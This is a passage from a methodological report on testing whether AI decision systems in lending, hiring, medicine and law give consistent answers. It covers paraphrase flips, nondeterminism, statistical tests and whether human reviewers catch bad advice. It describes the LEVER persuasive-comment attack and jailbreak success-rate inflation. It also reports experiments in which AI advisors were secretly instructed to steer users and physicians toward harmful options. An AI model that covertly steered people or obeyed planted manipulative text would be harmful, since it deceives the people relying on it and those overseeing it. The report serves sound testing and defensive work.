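Delaunay also shuffled the answer options. This changed 9.8% of answers from the smallest Tev1 model and 2.9% from a larger one, but at most 1.3% from the others he tested. An operator can run this test easily because nobody has to judge whether a shuffled list still means the same thing.

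The confidence figure offers less protection against such faults than a reviewer might expect from its name. In all seven models, it was just the top probability, rescaled. For a fixed number of options, sorting cases by confidence gives the same order as sorting by top probability, so a reviewer who already has the top probability learns nothing more from the confidence figure.

The confidence figure can even mislead when software combines options. Suppose a loan model returns 0.40 for "approve", 0.30 for "refuse" and 0.30 for "send to a loan officer", and the lender's software merges the last two into "don't approve automatically". The software chooses the merged option because its probability is 0.60, but the confidence is still the 0.10 it calculated from the 0.40 for "approve". The operator should recalculate the confidence after merging.

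The meaning of confidence also changed between versions of Ollama, the program Delaunay used to run the models. Version 0.40.13 calculated it from *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the options:

confidence = 1 + (Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) / ln *K*

where *K* is the number of options. Version 0.40.16 used the rescaled top probability. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, confidence rose from 0.632 to 0.844. If an operator sends cases below 0.80 to a person, the update would have let the software decide this case alone, although the model's answer and probabilities were the same. A tester who compared only the decisions, or even the total variation distance, would have found no change. A comparison between versions should therefore include every field that the operator's rules use, and record where the case went next.

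The update also had a benefit, as bundling changed only 0.4% of Tev1-0.8B's yes/no answers under the newer version, compared with many under the older one. Delaunay did not test Jev, and other software may run the same models differently, so these rates apply only to the versions he used.

His triage cases also show how easily two different questions can seem equivalent. When asked whether a patient "requires immediate care", the larger models answered yes for all the most critical patients and for 72% to 100% of those who were urgent but stable. When the question specified life-saving resuscitation and excluded urgent cases, they stopped answering yes for the urgent patients, and accuracy rose by 15 to 25 percentage points. The original question was ambiguous and most of the models had interpreted it sensibly, so the changed answers are not evidence that the models are unstable.

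### Typos, tone and gender in medical advice

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether the way patients write affects the advice they get. They took patients' messages from invented cancer cases and real health questions on Reddit, edited them in nine ways and sent them to four language models, including GPT-4. Another model then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or receive other clinical resources.

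The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their advice varied even for identical messages. The researchers therefore submitted the original messages repeatedly and reported only the additional changes caused by the edits. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

| Edit | Advice to manage at home | Advice to see a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 |
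| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 |

The figures for tone are harder to interpret than those for spaces. A language model wrote the dramatic versions, which were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and a dramatic description of pain may suggest that the pain is worse. Extra spaces have no medical meaning, so their 6.4-point effect is stronger evidence of a fault, even though it is smaller than the effect of tone.

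On average, the edits increased wrong advice to stay at home by about four percentage points, which could delay treatment, but overall accuracy did not change. Extra spaces also caused about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. The flip rate gives equal weight to wrongly telling a patient to stay at home and wrongly sending one to a clinic, so a medical tester should count these errors separately.

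One way to check whether an edit is irrelevant is to show both versions to experts. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that they changed their treatment decisions less than language models did when a patient's gender or style of language changed. This makes it less likely that the edits contained medical information that only the models noticed, though it doesn't prove that the clinicians' decisions were right.

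### Hard legal cases

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used the simplest of the five comparisons on very difficult questions. They took 500 cases in which a US federal appeals court had split two to one, changed the names, and had a model summarize the facts and each side's best arguments. They then asked each of three models 20 times, at temperature zero, who should win each case. They called a model unstable on a question if any of its 20 answers differed.

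| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These percentages differ from flip rates. If a model gave the less common answer 5% of the time, 20 independent runs would have about a 64% chance of revealing the instability, while a single repeat would disagree with the original less than 10% of the time. The 20-run method is therefore better at detecting when an answer depends on chance, though the flip rate gives a better estimate of how many people this affects.

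Claude was a quarter as likely as GPT-4o to be unstable, but it agreed with the court slightly less often. Low agreement is unsurprising in cases that divided the judges, but it means Claude's consistency was little reason to trust its answers. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be more stable.

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments. A lawyer who asked once would receive a well-reasoned opinion with no sign that the next one might favor the other side, so reading the explanation is not a substitute for repeating the question.

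### Free-text advice in a military crisis

Some systems recommend a course of action in free text instead of choosing from fixed options. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) compared such recommendations by meaning. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise a president during a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan.

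They used BERTScore, which represents the words of two texts as numerical vectors and measures how closely the vectors match. They defined inconsistency as one minus this score, averaged over all pairs of 20 answers. To interpret this measure, they first altered texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

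All five models exceeded this level when answering the same prompt repeatedly at a temperature of 1. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, one advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and the other spending $200 million to speed up automated defenses. The researchers then set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models they tested this way, rewording caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2. Setting the temperature to zero therefore does not make advice consistent if different officers describe the same crisis in different words.

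The models are outdated and the study covers one scenario, but its method is still useful for free-text systems. A tester should calibrate the measure in the same way on texts from the actual task, because changing "advance" to "withdraw" could reverse an order while barely affecting the score.

### Are decisions less consistent on unusual inputs?

It seems plausible that they would be, because a model's training data contains few similar cases. The studies above provide only indirect, mixed evidence.

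Heavier damage to the input lowers accuracy more. In Delaunay's tests, typing errors in 20% of the longer words lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points, while removing capitals and punctuation, or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed it by at most 4 points. These results compare different edits, so they don't show whether the same edit affects unusual cases more than ordinary ones.

In the legal study, longer questions were slightly less stable for Gemini (a correlation of −0.12) but not for the other two models. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, though about 12 would be expected if their instability were unrelated. Most unstable questions were therefore specific to one model, so a tester can't assume that difficult cases from one system will expose the same fault in another.

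The personality audit also compared groups of people, with conflicting results. Humantic AI's extraversion rankings were less stable over a month for people whose first language was not English, with a correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.96 overall. For Crystal, the correlations for two traits fell below 0.90 among people whose first language was English when the file format changed. These groups had only 33 and 56 members, and neither was rare among the participants.

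Decisions on unusual inputs might also flip more often because more of them are near the threshold, even if the model is no more sensitive to those inputs. Suppose that rewording flips 20% of decisions near the threshold and 1% of all others, for both ordinary and unusual cases. If 5% of ordinary cases and 30% of unusual ones are near the threshold, the flip rates are about 2% and 7%. Decisions on unusual cases can instead flip less often. A model that treats every blank credit history as a zero, as Rosa's lender did, may refuse all such applicants by such a wide margin that rewording the rest of the form never changes its decision.

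A tester can answer the question for a particular system by applying the same edits to ordinary and unusual cases, then comparing flip rates among cases with similar original scores. If the two groups' flip rates no longer differ, sending cases near the threshold to a person should help both groups. If they still differ, the model is reacting differently to the unusual inputs themselves, and the developers need to find out which field, format or kind of wording is responsible.

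## Checking that a changed decision is not chance

When Dana reworded her occupation, her score rose from 0.58 to 0.62 and she got the loan. The new wording may have caused this, but the system might also have given her 0.62 if she had sent the first version again. One pair of results can't show which explanation is right without the baseline flip rate, which is how often the decision changes when the same application is resubmitted.

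### Why the same input can get different answers

Hosted models can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, for example, while subtracting first gives 0.1. This affects a decision as follows:

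1. The provider processes requests from several customers together, in a *batch*.
2. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes.
4. The model's probabilities shift slightly, and a close decision can flip.

Thinking Machines sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test such software took 42 seconds instead of 26. An operator that runs its own model can choose to use the slower software, but someone testing another company's product usually can't.

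Measurements of how often a model's text varies overstate how often its decisions vary, because small differences can grow over a long answer. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, an older model, wrote something different about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. Many of those differences would not change a recommendation.

Rounding mostly affects decisions where the top options are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a very small model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top-ranked next token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and all 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two options were almost tied. For a yes/no question, a tie that close means a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51. Running the texts one at a time again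 changed nothing, so batching must have caused the changes. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four larger models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

A tester can also miss the variation. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, texts of 512 tokens gave identical results at every batch size tested, but at 384 tokens, more than half the steps shifted slightly in batches of 8 or 16. Repeats should therefore use inputs of realistic length and run at different times of day. The tester also has to switch off caching, or the service may return a stored answer.

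The system may change during the test. Providers can release a new version under the same model name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The two tests gave opposite results on whether harmful or helpful behavior prevailed in long conversations. Outside data can change too, as when a lending system looks up an applicant's credit record again and gets a newer one. Khatchadourian therefore separates live reruns from replays that keep the looked-up data fixed.

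If a tester submits all the originals on Monday and all the edited copies on Friday, a system update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the edit. The tester can avoid this by submitting originals, unchanged repeats and edited copies in random order over the same period. The unchanged repeats then give a baseline flip rate that includes every source of variation present during the test, even those the tester doesn't know about.

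### Comparing an edit with an unchanged repeat

In this invented example, a tester submits 200 loan applications, then resubmits each one twice, once unchanged and once with an edit. Six decisions change on the unchanged repeat and 26 change after the edit, including three that change both times.

| | Flips after the edit | Stays the same after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flips on the unchanged repeat** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
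| **Stays the same on the unchanged repeat** | 23 | 171 | 194 |
| **Total** | 26 | 174 | 200 |

To check whether the edit causes more flips than a plain repeat, the comparison uses the 23 cases that flip only after the edit and the 3 that flip only on the repeat. The 171 cases that never flip and the 3 that flip both times don't show a difference between the two. A case may flip both times because its first answer was a rare one.

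If the edit had no effect, the edited copy would be just another repeat, and each of these 26 cases would be equally likely to fall on either side. A *sign test* gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 23 to 3, in either direction:

*p* = 2 × (1 + 26 + 325 + 2,600) / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.00009

The numbers in brackets count the ways 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 26 cases can fall on the smaller side. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference. This calculation is the exact version of *McNemar's test*, the name used in statistical software. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free program that uses the exact version for fewer than 25 such cases and an approximation for more. Here the approximation would give about 0.0002, which leads to the same conclusion.

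The *p*-value doesn't tell the operator how large the effect is. The edited copies flipped in 13% of cases, but 3% flipped without any edit, so the figure to report is the excess of 10 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(23 + 3 − (23 − 3)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.0245

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 percentage points.

A tester can narrow the interval by adding cases or repeating each case more often. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that these reduce different kinds of noise. Repeats average out the variation in a model's answers to one question, but not the variation due to which questions are in the test. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 percentage points before the difference was statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging repeated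 answers lowered this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. But a tester who submits 20 applications 100 times each will learn a lot about those applicants without learning much about others.

### Flips that barely cross the threshold

Suppose an application's score varies by up to 0.01 when it is run again unchanged, and the decision threshold is 0.60. An edit that raises the score from 0.595 to 0.605 may have had no effect, while one that raises it to 0.66 almost certainly did. Testers can therefore count a changed decision only if the new score passes the threshold by a set margin. They should base the margin on the unchanged runs and choose it before seeing the results.

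Requiring a margin can greatly lower an attack's measured success rate. Wang and colleagues required a margin of a tenth of the scale when they tested LEVER, their attack with persuasive comments. This lowered LEVER's success rate on Jev from 44.9% to 34.7%, and from 43% to 19% on film reviews that Jev rated on a five-level scale.

A margin makes it more likely that the edit caused the flip, but an applicant who scores 0.595 is refused just like one who scores 0.50. To estimate how many people get a different decision, the tester should count all flips and subtract the baseline.

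### How searching inflates the flip rate

The paired example allowed one edited copy per case. A search allows many, which also gives chance more opportunities. If an unchanged input flips 1.4% of the time and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one flip in 64 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.59

A search that did nothing except resubmit the same input would then "succeed" in about 59% of cases.

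Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in research on getting chat models to comply with harmful requests. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the older one had only one. They compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. They also sent unaltered requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 elaborate methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge of success.

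For decision models, the 59% is probably far too high because real flips cluster on a few unstable cases. The 1.4% in the formula is the rate at which Jev's decisions changed when Wang and colleagues repeated their questions. Of the three kinds of question, only the long stories had any flips, at a rate of 4.4%. Applying the formula only to the stories, which made up about a third of the questions, lowers the expected share of questions with at least one flip from 59% to about 30%. If the flips came from a handful of stories where the decision is always close, the true share could be only a few percent.

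A tester can't work out from the average flip rate how much a search would find by chance. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature barely changed the average success rate of a single try, except at the highest settings. But it spread the successes over more requests, so a larger share of requests had at least one success in 49 tries.

A tester can measure how often chance alone changes a decision by submitting each case unchanged as many times as the search is allowed to query it. For 216 cases and 64 queries each, this takes 13,824 queries, which cost about 58 cents at Jev's advertised price and a thousand tokens per query. If the search changes the decision in 35% of cases, and unchanged submissions change it at least once in 4%, chance explains little of the result.

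Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used a similar control on an AI agent that answers questions about datasets. They ran the agent 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on a copy with every column shuffled, which destroys any relationship in the data. On one of the 11 datasets, the agent's answers leaned significantly toward "yes", which would have seemed reliable without the control, but they overlapped too much with its answers on the shuffled data.

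### Resubmitting the original and the successful input

The control shows how many successes to expect by chance, but not which ones they are. To identify them, the tester has to resubmit both the original and the successful input several times, because the original decision may also have been due to chance. If an unedited application is approved half the time and the tester happened to start from a refusal, the approval of an edited copy is only weak evidence that the edit made a difference.

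The repeats must be new queries. The search selected the successful answer because it was a flip, so including it among the repeats would bias the result toward success. The tester also has to decide in advance how many repeats must agree. The table shows how often an edited input would pass under two possible rules, assuming the repeats are independent.

| How often the edited input really gives the new decision | Passes if all five repeats agree | Passes if at least four of five agree |
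|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 3% | 19% |
| 90% | 59% | 92% |
| 99% | 95% | 99.9% |

The stricter rule rejects nearly all edits that work only about half the time, but it also rejects four in ten edits that work 90% of the time. An edit that works 90% of the time would still be very useful to an applicant, so a tester who uses this rule should report the rejected cases as unstable, not as failed attacks.

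Wang and colleagues did not use repeat queries to confirm changed decisions during their search. Afterwards, they submitted each of the 75 successful inputs for Jev five more times with caching off. For 72 of them, Jev gave the new decision all five times. For 71 of the 75, Jev also answered the original question correctly at least four times out of five. The same check on five other models confirmed all 225 successes. Very few of LEVER's flips are therefore due to chance, even though the search could make up to 100 queries per case.

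### Related cases and many edits

The interval in the paired example assumes that the 200 cases are independent. Suppose they are instead résumés for ten jobs, with 20 applicants for each. If the hiring tool misreads one advertisement, many of those 20 decisions may flip for the same reason. Treating the 20 decisions as independent then makes the result look more certain than it is.

A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With 20 résumés per job and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 4.8 times as large, and the 200 résumés carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. The excess is still 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval now runs from about −0.5 to 20.5, which includes zero, so the edit may have no effect.

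The tester rarely knows the correlation. Kaplan, who asked each question in six paraphrases, resampled whole questions instead. For the hiring tool, the tester would draw ten jobs at random from the ten in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculate the excess from all their résumés. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides formulas for the same purpose. Ten groups are too few for either method to be reliable, and the rates in Chen and Xiao's résumé study were uncertain even with 17 occupations. Testing 100 jobs with two résumés each would give much better evidence than testing ten jobs with 20 each.

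Testing many edits also makes a false finding more likely. If a tester tries 20 edits that have no effect and accepts any result with *p* below 0.05, the chance of at least one false finding is up to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) for independent tests. *Holm's method* keeps this chance to at most 5%. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19 and so on, and accepts results until one is above its threshold. The edit in the paired example, with its *p*-value of 0.00009, would pass even if it had the smallest *p*-value of 500 edits tested.

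The tester has to count every edit tried, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to a published ranking of nine language models, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighboring models in the ranking could have been due to chance, although the test had 14,042 questions. For a first screening, where a few false leads do little harm, the tester can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The tester can then check the accepted edits on new cases.

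### What zero flips shows

A test can find no flips even when the true flip rate is above zero. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no flips in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 300 cases, that probability is 5% when *r* is about 1%, so a test with no flips rules out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. A lender with 100,000 applications a year could still have up to about 1,000 flips a year.

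| Independent cases, none of which flip | Highest flip rate still consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same figures. Software that reports a two-sided interval gives a slightly higher limit, about 1.2% for 300 cases. The limit is higher again if the cases are related. Testing 300 copies of one application with different names shows almost nothing about other applications.

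The limit also applies only to the edits tested. Even if the decisions on 300 applications stay the same after one rewording each, a search might find a wording that changes many of them.

### Average rates and worst cases

A lender may want to know how many applicants get a different decision because of how they worded their application. The tester takes a random sample of applications, edits them in ways that occur in ordinary use, and reports how much more often the decision changes, on average, than it does at baseline. Searching for wordings that change the decision would bias this estimate, because it selects wordings that few applicants would use.

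The lender may also want to know how many refused applicants could get approved if they, or a broker, tried hard enough. To find out, testers need to search with a realistic query budget, then repeat the inputs that succeed. The answers can be very different for the same system. LEVER's 34.7% doesn't mean that a third of Jev's ordinary decisions depend on chance remarks, and the 1.4% for a neutral note doesn't mean the system is safe from someone who searches.

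The 95% interval for LEVER's rate runs from 28.7% to 41.3%, but it accounts only for chance in which questions were in the test. Repeating the search on the same questions can also change the result. Three runs on a subset of 59 flipped 21, 24 and 22 decisions. No interval accounts for attacks that nobody tried, so a search gives only a lower bound on how many decisions are open to manipulation.

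## Testing whether the human decision-maker catches the fault

Flip rates describe what a system recommends, but in many organizations a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer recognizes a manipulated application and refuses it anyway, the manipulation has failed. An attack that fools the model is therefore "only halfway successful", as Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) put it in *Position*.

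Human review protects applicants only if the reviewers notice bad recommendations, and a tester can measure how often they do. Operators often respond to a high flip rate by pointing out that a person makes the decision. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which four in five organizations with such tools for hiring said that a person reviews an application before they reject it.

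### Setting up the test

The tester starts with cases with a known right answer where an edit reliably flips the AI's recommendation. Reviewers decide these cases with either the right or the wrong recommendation, without knowing which. Each reviewer sees only one version of a case, because anyone who saw both would spot the difference.

Both the model and the reviewer receive the manipulated document, so text that persuaded the model may also persuade the reviewer. To separate the two effects, the tester can prepare four versions of each case. For Lena's bookkeeping application, the manipulation might be a paragraph arguing that her two busy years are worth the required three.

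| | Tool recommends rejection (correct) | Tool recommends an interview (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Original résumé** | The ordinary case | Effect of the wrong advice alone |
| **Résumé with the added paragraph** | Effect of the paragraph alone | The manipulation as it would happen in practice |

A fifth version, with the original résumé and no recommendation, shows how often reviewers get the case wrong without help. Text that people can't see in the real document, such as white letters on a white page, has to stay hidden in the test too.

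Inconsistent recommendations need a different comparison, because each one looks normal on its own. The loan officer who receives Milan's application sees an ordinary score of 0.58 and has no reason to compare it with Dana's, which scored 0.62 with the same finances. The tester should give the two applications to different officers and count how often the final decisions differ. Officers also disagree when they have no scores, so the tester needs to measure that rate as a baseline.

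Reviewers in the test should have the same time, records and incentives as they do at work. Some face pressure to agree with the system. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who rejects bad advice in an experiment, where nobody can sue, might accept it in a hospital.

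The tester should record how often reviewers accept wrong advice, how often they reject sound advice and whether they notice anything unusual. Reviewers should be asked what they noticed only after all the cases, since asking after each one would make them suspicious. Asking whether the tool was helpful is a poor substitute for these measures. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, with an AI advisor. Some advisors had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisors raised the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly five to eight times, yet between 76% and 87% of their users called them helpful.

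### From wrong recommendations to wrong decisions

Suppose a system gets 100 cases right, and an edit then flips 30 of its recommendations. If reviewers reject a fifth of those 30, they catch 6, and 24 wrong decisions remain.

That calculation leaves out the sound advice that reviewers reject. For decisions with two options, the share of wrong final decisions is

*E* = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*

where *f* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept and *b* is the share of sound ones that they reject. If reviewers in the example also reject 10% of the 70 sound recommendations, they add 7 wrong decisions, for a total of 31. Without any reviewers, there would have been 30.

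A smaller share of overrides is usually correct in live use, where manipulation is rarer. If 100 of 10,000 applications contain a successful manipulation, the same reviewers catch 20 of them but overrule 990 sound recommendations. An operator could present these 1,010 overrides as proof of careful review, although only about 2% stopped a manipulation.

A test with many wrong recommendations can also change how reviewers behave. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two opposite tendencies. *Automation bias* means following a tool even when available information shows it is wrong, and *algorithm aversion* means ignoring a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Reviewers who meet an obvious error in every third case may start to distrust everything, so their results would be a poor guide to how reviewers perform in a job where errors are rare.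 Using fewer wrong recommendations avoids this, but the tester then needs more reviewers to get a precise result.

### How closely reviewers follow bad advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this on résumé screening. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates for an interview, with four minutes for each job. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations designed to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias imitated the preferences of real language models.

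The table shows the results for the eight better-paid jobs. The last column gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates.

| Recommendations | Share favoring white candidates | Participants favoring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favor white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favor non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
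| Always favor white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always favor non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no racial preference of their own, but they copied moderate bias in the recommendations nearly exactly and resisted only slightly when the bias was extreme. Hiring experience made no significant difference, and even people who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by some of them.

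However, the study's design made the advice easy to accept. The four qualified candidates were equally strong, so choosing any one of them was not a mistake, and the bias became visible only across many decisions. The simulated tool never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the study doesn't show whether people would have followed it to an obviously bad choice. Participants still chose that candidate in 15% of the original trials, which the researchers excluded. The participants were also paid volunteers, not professional recruiters. The results are therefore better evidence about inconsistent treatment of similar people than about plainly wrong recommendations.

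Medical experiments have tested how physicians respond to plainly wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, an older model. Physicians offered suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower than those offered error-free ones. The training didn't fully protect them from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

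Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, found a much larger effect. They had 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, make decisions about patients in that field. Each physician used the same chat model under two conditions, one in which it had instructions to steer them toward the correct options and one in which it had instructions to steer them toward harmful ones. Harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%.

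When the AI had the harmful instructions, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of those 190 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected that it was systematically steering them. More clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians.

In this experiment, the researchers told the model to mislead and did not alter any case data, so it is evidence about whether reviewers detect bad advice, not about whether changed inputs produce it. The 2% is the rate of harmful decisions when the model was steering physicians toward the right answer, not when they decided alone. A chat model can also argue for its advice over several messages, which a credit score or a typed decision model can't do, so reviewers may find it easier to resist a bare number.

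### When the input is wrong and a person reviews the result

Researchers have rarely altered a system's input and then had people review its output. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. Their search relied on keywords and abstracts, so it may have missed some. Most research that does involve people tests separately whether an altered input fools a person and whether it fools a model, so it doesn't show what happens when the person sees the model's answer first.

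A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to the missing experiment. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as past welfare cases and criminal history. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

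For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, much as Rosa's lender treated her missing credit history as a zero. Some workers therefore saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

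This is the best case for relying on human review, because reviewers often have information that the system lacks. The hotline workers had heard the call and could look up the records themselves. The evidence also comes from experienced staff making real decisions, unlike most of the experiments on bad advice. But most of the errors were small, and they were not randomly assigned. The recalculated score is also only a better estimate of risk, so a worker who departed from the displayed score was not necessarily right.

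Reviewers may also catch errors in one direction more often than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenses. A tester should therefore include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and report the results for each separately.

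Whether the Allegheny result carries over to manipulation depends on where the reviewer's information comes from. A loan officer can correct Rosa's score by calling her previous bank. But if an applicant has understated expenses that nobody verifies, the officer sees the same false figure the model used. Reviewers can therefore catch data-processing faults more easily than false statements they have no way to check. Dana's rewording is even harder to catch, because every fact in her application is true and nothing in it would prompt a check.

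### What might help reviewers

**Deciding before seeing the advice** lets reviewers compare it with their own judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming an independent judgment. The first decision also gives the tester a baseline without extra work. However, deciding first takes more of the reviewer's time and doesn't protect against text in the file that persuades people directly.

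**Showing the source of each input** could help a reviewer notice that "0 months of credit history" came from a blank field, or that an employer never confirmed a claim. The evidence is indirect. Allegheny's workers had access to the underlying records and overrode many wrong scores, but De-Arteaga and colleagues did not compare them with workers who lacked that access.

**Running the AI again without outside text** can show the reviewer that a stranger's comment changed the recommendation. The Provenance Gate already makes this comparison, but Wang and colleagues tested only the software and did not measure how reviewers respond.

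The nearest evidence comes from a randomized trial of a different second check, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they received both aids together, the trial can't show how much the traffic light contributed. An attacker who fools ChatGPT might also fool the other three models, just as the altered loan applications fooled more than one credit model.

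**Explanations** show limited promise. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave AI explanations to 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it over no explanation. Experts may benefit more, because they can check an explanation against what they already know. In the research that Columbia DBMI describes, experienced primary care physicians handled the AI's mistakes much better.

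The evidence that training and feedback help reviewers catch faults is weak so far. In Wilson and colleagues' study, taking a test of unconscious racial associations before screening résumés appeared to increase choices that went against stereotypes by 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Operators also cannot assume that reviewers will learn a tool's faults on the job, because *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

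To test any of these aids, the tester should run the same cases with and without it and count both the wrong recommendations that reviewers accept and the sound ones they reject. Suppose a warning message raises the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject from 20% to 40%, but also raises the share of sound ones they reject from 2% to 12%. If 30 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, the number of wrong decisions rises from about 25 to 26, even though reviewers catch twice as many wrong recommendations.

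## Recording, reporting and retesting a finding

When an edit changes a decision, developers have to reproduce the result before they can fix its cause, and the operator has to be convinced that the edit should not have mattered. Both depend on what the tester wrote down at the time.

### What to record

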